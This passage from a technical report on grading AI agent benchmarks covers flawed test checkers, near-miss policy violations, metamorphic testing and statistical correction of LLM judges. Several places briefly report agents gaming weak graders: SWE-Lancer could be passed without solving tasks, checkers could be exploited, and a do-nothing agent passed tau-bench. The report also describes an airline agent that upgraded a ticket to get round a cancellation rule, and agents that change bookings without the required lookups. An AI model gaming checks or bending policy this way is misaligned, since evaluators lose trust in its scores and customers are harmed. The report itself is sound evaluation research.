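The study has other limits. Gurram developed the extraction rules while inspecting some of the same traces, so the rules may fit this data unusually well. The agents' instructions did not list the arguments each tool expects. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%, so the scores are poor evidence of what these models can do elsewhere. The open-weight models' tool logs had not been kept, so the validator could check only their final answers, which is a more lenient test.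 The agents are also old by late 2026. None of this affects the main finding about how far graders can differ on the same traces.

### Passing without doing the task

A program can also apply its rule correctly and still pass an agent that has none of the ability under test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, therefore separate two requirements:

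- *Task validity*: an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability that the task is meant to measure.
- *Outcome validity*: the grader passes an episode if and only if the agent succeeded.

Outcome validity combines soundness and completeness, as Barr and colleagues defined them for software tests. Task validity is an additional requirement, and τ-bench shows why it matters. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so an agent that does nothing passes. That agent outscores one based on GPT-4o, which passes 35%. Because the do-nothing agent would pass the same tasks on every attempt, its pass^8 would also be 38%.

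Im's boundary check has the same gap, since it would count the silent agent's episodes as correct refusals. To close it, the program must check for evidence that the agent considered the request, such as a ticket lookup or a stated refusal.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two requirements into the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. The checklist's advice depends on the type of check. For state comparison, the answer key should cover every state a successful agent could reach, and the program should also compare data the task gives no reason to change. For string matching, the program should accept equivalent wordings, detect a "not" before the right answer, and reject an answer that lists every possibility. For unit tests, people should review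 the tests, and designers should measure how much of the code the tests run.

The size of the errors varied widely:

- In KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics processors, the tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the live websites had changed. This understated one agent's success on those tasks by 28 points.
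- In WebArena, which tests web agents, flaws in matching and judging inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.
- SWE-Lancer did not isolate its test files from the agent, so an agent could score 100% without solving a single task.

The count of seven flawed benchmarks out of ten therefore mixes minor faults with fatal ones. The sample is also small, and Zhu and colleagues chose it partly for popularity. But popular benchmarks have had more users to find their faults, so there is little reason to expect obscure ones to be better.

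Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The grader searched the database's log for the word SLEEP without checking whether the database had executed the command, which inflated scores by 32.5%.

Capable agents may exploit gaps like these in a checker, so a higher score does not always mean better work.

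### Coding tests that are too weak or too strict

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Two audits in 2026 still found serious faults of opposite kinds in its tests.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that had passed the tests. They first added tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. They then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote further tests to reject them. They strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

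Earlier audits had found far fewer such faults. Work cited by Zhu and colleagues found that wrong patches passed the tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The number of weak tests found seems to depend heavily on how hard the auditors try to break them, so a benchmark that has passed one audit may still have many weak tests.

OpenAI's engineers instead reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is at least 16% of the full benchmark. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, only a specific implementation could pass the tests. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer wrote but the task never mentions, so a working solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered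 features missing from the description. One description covers a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

A model can do better on tests like these by relying on memory. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and a model that remembers the original fix may also remember the function name the tests require.

The two audits are compatible because one examined patches that pass, where weak tests show up, and the other examined patches that fail, where overly strict tests show up. But fixing one fault can cause the other. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues' first set of new tests was too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests depended on details of the original fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed them before computing their results, but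 the one-in-five figure still depends on the remaining tests rejecting only bad patches.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% are sound, at least ten percentage points of that score come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

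In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The biggest difference was in weak tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

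### Repairing WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. Many of its original checks compared text, which is one reason the rule-based programs in Lù and colleagues' study missed so many successes.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed a sample of failed episodes from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In about two-thirds of these, the agent had done the task acceptably, and in the rest the task was broken. WebArena's answer matching had the most false fails, at 21.7% of the reviewed failures. In one episode, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the program marked the episode as failed.

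Some developers corrected benchmark errors themselves. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent, corrected 71 WebArena tasks with wrong labels before reporting the agent's score. Private corrections like these make a team's results more accurate but harder to compare with those of other teams.

*WebArena Verified* is a public repair of the benchmark. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the grading. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains the new grading. The agent returns a structured answer with separate fields for the type of operation, the outcome and any data it found. The grading program converts the data to a standard form before comparing it with the answer key, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. It also reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the website, which records the pages the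 agent opened and the changes it submitted. The grading uses no LLM judge, and anyone with the saved answer and log can regrade an episode without running the websites.

Separate fields help prevent false passes as well as false fails. Suppose a task asks for data, and the agent opens the right page but never reports the data. The original program could pass this episode because it checked only the page. The new one fails it because the agent did not report a retrieval. The outcome field has codes such as "not found" and "action not allowed", so an agent can no longer pass an impossible task by saying nothing.

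The new grading reduced false fails by about 11% for the one baseline agent that the developers tested, a modest improvement that might be larger or smaller for other agents. The grading also requires a structured answer, so an agent that does the task but fills in the form incorrectly will fail. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely have trouble with the format. An airline's agent could not talk to customers in this format, but it could fill in such a form after the conversation.

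### Violations behind a correct final state

A customer says she booked her flight this morning and wants to cancel. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without looking up the booking. She was telling the truth, so the final database is correct and the episode passes. If she had been lying, the agent would have made a forbidden cancellation.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near miss and describe a way to find such cases automatically:

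1. A language model translates the written policy into short programs called guards. One guard, for example, looks up when the customer booked and checks whether 24 hours have passed.
2. For each call in the trace that changes data, a detection program runs the relevant guards and notes which information they look up.
3. It searches the agent's earlier tool calls for the same information, whichever tool supplied it.
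4. If the agent never obtained the information but the final database is correct, the episode contains a near miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models on a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks, for 200 episodes each. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of episodes with a state-changing call. These percentages understate how often passing episodes contain a skipped check, because the totals include failed episodes. Qwen2.5-72b, for example, made state-changing calls in 144 episodes but passed only about 78 of its 200 episodes.

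*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts calls instead of episodes, and only in episodes that passed. An ordinary agent made 25.4% of its state-changing calls without a required look-up on the airline tasks, and 47.6% on the retail tasks. The rate was 0% on the telecom tasks, which the paper attributes to a limitation of the check, not to better behaviour.

How much these near misses matter depends on the rule. Agents in Rabinovich and colleagues' study most often skipped looking up whether a new flight had the status "available". The tool for that look-up was one of two that the researchers had added to the benchmark, so the rates might be lower with the original tools. Taking a customer's word about a booking date or a membership discount is more serious, because a dishonest customer can profit from it.

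The method's accuracy also depends on the code that the language model writes. One of the researchers labelled about 400 episodes by hand and found near misses in 7%. Detection code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1 Codex found every near miss but raised enough false alarms to put the rate at 17% for one agent and 20% for the other. Unlike a judge's verdicts, though, the code can be checked once and then run unchanged on every episode. It covers only rules about changing data, not others such as what the agent may disclose or when it must ask for confirmation.

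A policy violation can also get full marks because the policy is unclear. *Soteria* (2026) describes a customer who asked an airline agent to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, much as Claude Opus 4.5 had done to change a flight, and then cancelled both. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a workaround the policy does not permit, but the benchmark gave full credit. If the benchmark's program compared the whole database, the stored answer must have included the upgrade, which would mean the designers considered it acceptable.

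Even the maintainers of these tasks have not settled the question. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven airline tasks in which the policy allows more than one reasonable answer. The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven of these, but the maintainers edited the customers' instructions and the stored answers and left the policy unchanged. Two tasks depend on the same clause, yet a workaround is now allowed in the stored answer to one and refused in the stored answer to the other. A program will enforce both answers every time. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* argues for adding one clarifying rule to the policy, which would also give the agent a fair chance to know what is expected.

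### Work that is hard to check

If evaluators rely on programs, they may test only what programs can check. An agent could then earn a high reliability score for cancelling bookings while nobody measures how well it handles a complaint. Caban raises this as a question of content validity, which is whether a benchmark covers everything it claims to measure or only the part that is easy to score. A review that Caban cites gives some reason for concern, since 83% of the 84 papers it covered measured technical performance but only 30% included any evaluation centred on people.

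One reply is that most open-ended tasks have parts with definite answers. If an agent has to email a customer about a refund, for example, a program can check that the refund in the database is the right amount and that the email states that amount and names the correct booking. A person or an LLM judge then assesses whether the email is clear and considerate. The grading notes that Chong and colleagues used divide the work in a similar way, though an LLM judge checked each note.

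*TimeWarp* (2026) uses programs to check 229 of its 231 web tasks and an LLM judge for the other two. On a set of recorded runs, the programs and a GPT-5.1 judge gave the same verdict 99.87% of the time. These figures support program checks less strongly than they appear to, because designers who want to use programs will tend to choose tasks that suit programs.

When a task is split into parts, checks on each part can miss problems with the whole result. An email can contain every required fact and still confuse the customer, and a research report can cite real figures in support of a bad argument. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, trained reviewers grade each result as a whole, though OpenAI accepts that this takes a lot of resources. Programs can still reduce how much reviewers have to read on such tasks. If a program finds that the refund is wrong, the episode has failed,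 and nobody needs to assess the tone of the email.

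## Tests that need no answer key

Most of the programs described so far compare an episode with a result worked out beforehand. A live airline service has no such results, but its operators know that two customers who make the same request about the same kind of ticket should get the same treatment. A program can test for that even if nobody has worked out which treatment is right.

### From shortest paths to bookings

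Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose output is impractical to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest would mean solving the problem again. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from *a* to *c* must be as long as the one from *c* to *a*. The tester runs the program both ways, and if the lengths differ, the program has a bug.

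A rule of this kind is a *metamorphic relation*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication, which for two inputs is

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

where *f* is the program under test, *x*₁ is the original input and *x*₂ is the altered one. Whenever *R*ᵢ holds between the inputs, *R*ₒ must hold between the outputs. In the route example, *R*ᵢ is "the same two points, swapped" and *R*ₒ is "the same length". Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, stresses the economics: a tester defines a relation once and can then apply it to any number of inputs.

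For an agent, the input is the customer's request together with the database, and the output is the final database. Suppose a customer asks to cancel an economy ticket bought last week. The airline would not allow this, but it would if the ticket were business class or had been bought within the past 24 hours.

| Alteration | Final state of the booking |
|---|---|
| Reword the request | Should stay the same |
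| Reorder the fields in the booking record | Should stay the same |
| Change the customer's name everywhere | Should stay the same, apart from the name |
| Change the fare from economy to business | Should change |
| Move the purchase to this morning | Should change |

Anyone can write the relations in the first three rows, which require the result to stay the same, without reading the cancellation policy. The last two require the result to change, so whoever writes them has to know which facts the policy depends on.

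In one respect, this method suits agents better than chatbots, because testers can check exactly whether two agent runs leave matching databases. By contrast, two pieces of text can mean the same thing in different words, so testers of language models often compare them with a similarity score, which, as Terragni points out, effectively becomes part of the oracle.

Agents are riskier to test this way on a live service, though. Chen and colleagues warned that the extra test cases should not modify a production database. A reworded cancellation request could cancel a real ticket, so evaluators have to run such tests on a copy of the data.

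### What a violation proves

If two runs of equivalent tasks end in different states, and only one final state is acceptable, at least one run went wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The test also doesn't apply when a customer would accept either of two morning flights, since both results could be right.

A violation also does not show that the alteration caused the difference, because agents vary from run to run anyway. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, and two undisturbed runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. To measure the effect of rewording, an evaluator has to compare the violation rate after rewording with how often plain repeats differ.

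The violation rate also puts a floor under the error rate. Let *v* be the share of pairs that violate a relation of sameness. Each of those pairs contains at least one bad run out of two, so

average error rate ≥ *v* / 2.

In Kraishan's undisturbed runs, *v* was 36.7%. If each task had only one correct end state, this shows without an answer key that at least 18% of the runs ended in a wrong state. But the formula gives no upper limit on the error rate, which could be anything even if *v* were zero.

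### The agent that always cancels

An agent that cancels any booking when the customer asks will do so even when cancellation is forbidden. It will still cancel if an evaluator rewords the request, reorders the record or renames the customer, so it passes every test that checks whether its behaviour stays the same after such changes. Passing these tests is therefore no evidence that an agent behaves correctly.

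Consistent mistakes are common in practice too. Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests, using text tasks with known answers. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. This is probably because a model that misreads a question tends to misread its paraphrase in the same way. These are old models and short tasks, so the proportion for current agents could be quite different. In 11% of the tests, the relation failed even though the original answer was right. In some of these, the model had answered the altered question wrongly, an error that the existing labels could not have revealed.

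Relations of difference do expose an agent that always cancels, because it cancels both the economy ticket and the business ticket when the two bookings should end differently. They also expose an agent that always refuses.

| Agent | Relations of sameness | Relations of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Always cancels | Satisfied | Violated |
| Always refuses | Satisfied | Violated |
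| Cancels only what the policy forbids | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The agent in the last row gets every case backwards but still passes every test. This failure is plausible, because an agent that misread the 24-hour limit as a waiting period would behave this way when the purchase date changed. To catch it, the evaluator must specify refusal for economy and cancellation for business, which is an answer key for both tasks. Relations of difference can therefore detect an agent that ignores a relevant fact, but not one that consistently misapplies it.

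Two 2026 benchmarks use pairs of this kind and store the right response to each side. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a single change to the request, the data or the tools means that the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other. An agent that always acts gets half the tasks right but never both tasks in a pair. Across 17 models, average accuracy was 80.6% on tasks that called for action and 59.1% on tasks that called for restraint, so the typical model does tend to act when it shouldn't, like the agent that always cancels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both sides right in 59.5% of pairs. These figures depend partly on GPT-5.4, which judged the agents' replies.

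*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) graded its pairs without an LLM judge. Its agents handle NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns an asset, and some of these tokens have an account that can hold money. In one pair, the user gives the same instruction in both tasks, to transfer a token to Bob but keep the 50 digital dollars in its account. The agent should withdraw the money and then transfer the token if the account is unlocked, but leave the token where it is if the account is locked. Of 45 such pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded at both tasks in 42 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 37, while two of the 15 models did so in only one pair each.

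A low score on pairs may reflect the need to succeed twice rather than a separate weakness. If a model succeeds on a share *s* of single tasks and its successes are independent, it will pass *s*² of the pairs. Every model in Wang and colleagues' study scored within 5.4 percentage points of that figure. Pairs are useful because an agent gets no credit for a fixed habit.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

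Evaluators can also alter what happens while the agent works. In *fault injection*, a program between the agent and its tools replaces some of the tools' replies with timeouts, malformed replies or replies with a renamed field. If the tool works again on the next attempt, the final booking should be the same as without the fault, which is another relation of sameness.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate to each tool call, so tasks with more calls are more likely to include a fault. At 10% per call, an agent that makes two calls has a 19% chance of at least one fault, and one that makes ten has a 65% chance. The study also generates its faults from fixed random seeds and uses the same seeds for every method, so that no method scores worse just because of an unlucky draw.

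Kraishan introduced one fault per run and compared the final state with the one the same model had reached without the fault, rather than with a stored answer.

| Fault | Same final state as an undisturbed run |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Of the four faults, only the missing tool clearly made a difference. An evaluator who assumed a baseline of 100% would have concluded that all four did serious damage.

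The final state doesn't show whether the agent noticed the fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded. These figures come from an LLM judge, whose agreement with one author's labels had a kappa of 0.69. Kraishan also used the benchmark's stored solutions to decide which tools to remove or rename, so the study still relied partly on a judge and known answers.

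Missing a silent fault is fair evidence against an agent only if the agent could have found it. If a flight database returns a wrong but believable price and nothing else in the system contradicts it, a careful employee would repeat the price too. *SSCBench* (2026) therefore includes only faults that the agent could discover before relying on the affected information. It also injects faults only into tasks that the agent has already solved without one.

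### ReliabilityBench

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined repeated runs, altered requests and tool faults in one measure, the *reliability surface*:

*R*(*k*, ε, λ) = average pass^k over tasks, with requests altered at intensity ε and tools failing at intensity λ.

*R*(1, 0, 0) is ordinary single-run success, and raising any of the three numbers makes the test harder. The alterations at ε = 0.1 include synonyms, new date formats and reordered constraints. Gupta adds paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-request corrections at ε = 0.2. The fault program is set to disturb about 17.5% of tool calls at λ = 0.2.

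The study covered 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two kinds of surrounding software: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a review after failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash's single-run success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% at ε = 0.2.

Each of those percentages is based on 160 episodes, so the drop amounts to 14 episodes. Each task supplies eight of the 160, so two tasks with confusing alterations could account for nearly all of the drop. Gupta also reports that rate limits, which make a tool refuse calls that come too often, did the most harm, but success was only 2.5 points lower than under a mixture of faults, a difference of two episodes out of 80. The advice to expect 70% to 80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark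 goes well beyond this evidence, in which *k* never exceeded 2.

ReliabilityBench also still needs an answer key. Gupta defines equivalence by final state, not by the wording of the reply, but in practice the relation is

*v*(altered run) = *v*(original run)

where *v* is a program written for that task. For a travel task, it checks that the right flight is confirmed in the right passenger's name. The relations allow one such program to grade many versions of a request, which saves work, but somebody still has to write it. Comparing the two final databases directly would avoid that, but the comparison could not detect the agent that always cancels.

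*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) is a much larger test, with 15,456 records from seven models, although each task involves only one tool call. Average success fell from 97.9% without alterations to 86.9% with light ones, 72.4% with medium ones and 49.1% with heavy ones. Changing tool names and descriptions did little harm (91.8% success), but changing the tools' replies reduced success to 45.5%. Code made the alterations and graded the results against stored answers.

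### Is it still the same task?

Some of that decline may not be evidence of fragility, because one of Zheng and colleagues' alterations removes evidence from a tool's reply and can leave the agent without the answer. A person who read 60 of the altered replies could recover the answer, at least in part, from all 20 of the light cases, 14 of the 20 medium ones and 7 of the 20 heavy ones.

Every relation that expects the same answer after a task is altered assumes that the altered task is equivalent to the original. When it isn't, an agent that correctly follows the new request will appear to violate the relation. Cho and colleagues reviewed more than 900 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. Faulty alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, a program that adds spelling mistakes changed "capital" to "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital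 of Chile?"

Paraphrases are the hardest alterations to verify. Language models usually write them, and often another model checks them. For *AgentRobustBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated a sample of altered texts from 1 to 5 for equivalence. In one example from the study, "standard deviation" became "variance measure" in the description of a tool's parameter. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so an agent that followed the new wording could supply the wrong number. Yet GPT-5.4 gave none of the sampled parameter descriptions a 1 or 2, the scores for a changed meaning. *AgentPerturb* (2026) is stricter, requiring each alteration to pass four separate checks by a model that took no part in writing the alterations. One check is that all numbers, dates and expected results are unchanged.

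This approach therefore still needs a judge, but for a different and easier job. The judge compares two short texts instead of reading a long trace, and does so once per altered task instead of once per episode.

People can also check paraphrases in a reasonable amount of time. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three members of the research group compared 328 paraphrased instructions with the originals. They disagreed on 39. On review, eight of these proved ambiguous and one doubtful, because "fork" had become "tine". At an assumed two minutes per comparison, one person could check five paraphrases of each of GAIA's 165 tasks in 27.5 hours. Every later model and repeated run could then use the same paraphrases.

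Nine bad paraphrases out of 328 is an error rate of 2.7%, which can be too high for testing a reliable agent. At that rate, about 27 of 1,000 paraphrases would be faulty. If an agent's final state changed in 40 of the 1,000 pairs, faulty paraphrases might explain most of the violations. Evaluators should therefore at least read the paraphrases behind the violations they find, which takes far less time than reading every paraphrase.

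Some changes made by code preserve information by construction. For example, a program can reorder the fields of a booking record, then confirm that no information was lost by restoring the original order. Removing evidence fails this check because the program can't recover the evidence from the altered record. Renaming a customer is safe only if the program changes the name everywhere. If the old name remains in an email address, the agent may reasonably suspect fraud.

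Code can also verify that two versions of a task differ in a way that matters. Wang and colleagues' program confirms that the two starting states differ in exactly one fact. It then replays each version's stored solution on the other version and requires it to fail. Finally, it runs the two solutions one after the other, in both orders, and requires each combination to fail on at least one version. These checks show that the changed fact matters, but they depend on having a correct solution for each version.

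Rewording caused more trouble for Rabanser and colleagues' models than reformatted data did, but it is harder to certify. A practical compromise is for people to write and check a few dozen ways of asking for a cancellation, and for a program to fill in the names and reservation numbers. This covers fewer phrasings than a language model could produce, but a person has approved each one.

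## Estimates from a few labels or from agreement alone

Comparing an agent's runs with each other can reveal mistakes, but it can't show how often the agent succeeds. Human labels can show this, and a small random sample of labelled episodes is enough if the evaluator needs only an average. If a cheap grader has also judged every episode, the evaluator can use the labels to estimate the error in the grader's average.

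### Correcting a biased grader

*Sensitivity* is another name for recall, the share of good episodes that a grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad episodes that it rejects. The grader's observed pass rate combines correct passes with false ones:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

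Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. One of the paper's examples is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If one agent is right 40% of the time and another 90%, this judge will score them at 54% and 84%. These scores are too high for the weaker agent and too low for the stronger one, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 30. The formula recovers the true figures of 40% and 90%.

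The main judge in Im's study is a much harder case. It wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%, and 56.8% were correct, so

- sensitivity = (56.8 − 1.8) / 56.8, or about 0.97
- specificity = (43.2 − 39.9) / 43.2, or about 0.08
- sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.045, before rounding.

The judge's observed pass rate is 94.9%, and the formula corrects this to 56.8%. But dividing by 0.045 multiplies any sampling error by about 22. If the 2,160 episodes were independent, the judge's pass rate would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The correction raises this to 10.6 points, even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. An evaluator could get the same precision by labelling 22 episodes and ignoring the judge.

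In practice the error rates are also estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected pass rate as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the observed pass rate on *n* episodes, θ the true pass rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. People have labelled *m*₁ good episodes and *m*₀ bad ones. With 120 labels, the standard error for Im's judge comes to about 46 points, so the estimate could be almost anything. Simply averaging the 120 human verdicts would give a standard error of about 4.5 points. The correction is valid, but the judge's verdicts contain almost no information for it to recover.

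Statisticians call the divisor *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking and reporting J before trusting any corrected score.

### Error rates that change with the agent

Lee and colleagues show that an evaluator can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every later agent, provided that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an episode is good or bad. This holds even if a new agent succeeds much more or less often than the earlier ones.

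For agents, that condition often fails. A judge with fixed error rates would overstate the weakest agent's success rate the most. In the study of web agents by Lù and colleagues, however, the GPT-4o judge overstated the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL by 9.4 points but that of Llama 3.3, the weaker agent, by only 0.5. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports biases ranging from +9.7 to −18.6 percentage points on the same data when the correction for each agent used error rates measured on the others. This can happen even if the agent's identity is hidden from the judge, because agents differ in how long their traces are, which tools they call and how they fail.

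Using the same correction for two models can reverse the comparison between them. Fiedler had LLM judges grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, a shared correction was worse than none.

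The safe course is to label a sample for each agent. In the earlier illustration with 15 models, 100 labels per model at 20 minutes each would take 500 hours, or 2,000 hours if each of the four test conditions had its own sample. Even 2,000 hours is far less than the 16,500 needed to label everything.

### Prediction-powered inference

If every agent has its own labels anyway, there is a better way to use them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a model's predictions on a large unlabelled one. For pass rates, the estimate is

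average judge verdict on *N* unlabelled episodes + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on *n* labelled episodes

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The added term is an estimate of the judge's bias with its sign reversed. The variance is

Var(judge) / *N* + Var(human − judge) / *n*.

With many unlabelled episodes, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second part, which is small when the judge is seldom wrong.

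Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of episodes. People label 100, and a judge grades those and another 10,000. A good judge wrongly passes 5% of all episodes and wrongly fails 5%. A poor judge wrongly passes 25% and wrongly fails 5%, so it reports a pass rate of 90%. In the labelled sample, the poor judge will pass about 90 episodes and the people about 70. The correction is therefore −20 points, and the estimate is 70%. Both judges lead to the right answer on average, but not with the same precision:

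| Method | Standard error, good judge | Standard error, poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.2 points | 5.1 points |
| The same, with the best weight | 3.0 points | 4.5 points |

The poor judge makes the plain method worse than ignoring the judge. A later version called PPI++ fixes this by taking a weighted average, with weight λ on the prediction-powered estimate and 1 − λ on the average of the human labels. The best weight is

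λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(judge)]

which is 0.75 for the good judge and 0.22 for the poor one. With the best weight, the judge can't increase the variance, though in practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, even the plain method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Im's study, 120 labels would give a standard error of about 8.9 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 4.0 with PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not as direct evidence about the agent.

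Prediction-powered inference assumes nothing about how the judge makes mistakes, but it requires the labelled episodes to be a random sample of those the evaluator wants to describe. Labelling only the short traces would therefore bias the result. The judge must also not have been developed on the same labels. Evaluators should sample whole tasks or account for repeated runs when computing the standard error.

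The method can also estimate pass^8, but each labelled unit is then a group of eight runs of one task. The human verdict is 1 only if all eight runs succeeded. An annotator can stop at the first failure, but a group that passes needs eight labels. Judges are less useful here, because a single false fail among the eight runs makes the verdict on the whole group a fail.

### How many labels a judge can save

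Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such method can gain. They measure the gain by the factor by which the judge in effect multiplies the number of human labels, and prove that

gain ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. More judge verdicts bring the gain closer to this ceiling but can't raise it. The proof covers every unbiased estimator that uses pass-or-fail verdicts and a random sample of labels, and does not model how verdicts depend on the particular task.

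They then consider a judge that agrees with people on at least half of the episodes, but whose agreement rate is no higher than the agent's success rate. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the gain is at most 2. A hundred labels plus any number of judge verdicts are worth no more than 200 labels, so the judge saves at most half of the labelling.

A judge with a high agreement rate is still subject to this limit. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 100 episodes, and two judges each agree with people on 90. The first judge rejects all 10 bad episodes and 10 good ones, which gives a gain of 1.8. The second passes every episode, which gives a gain of 1, so it saves no labels.

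The graders in Im's study show what the formula means for real agents. The figures below follow from Im's weighted error rates, treating episodes as independent and assuming an unlimited number of unlabelled ones:

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | ρ² | What 120 labels become worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 121 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 153 |
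| Boundary check | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 171 |
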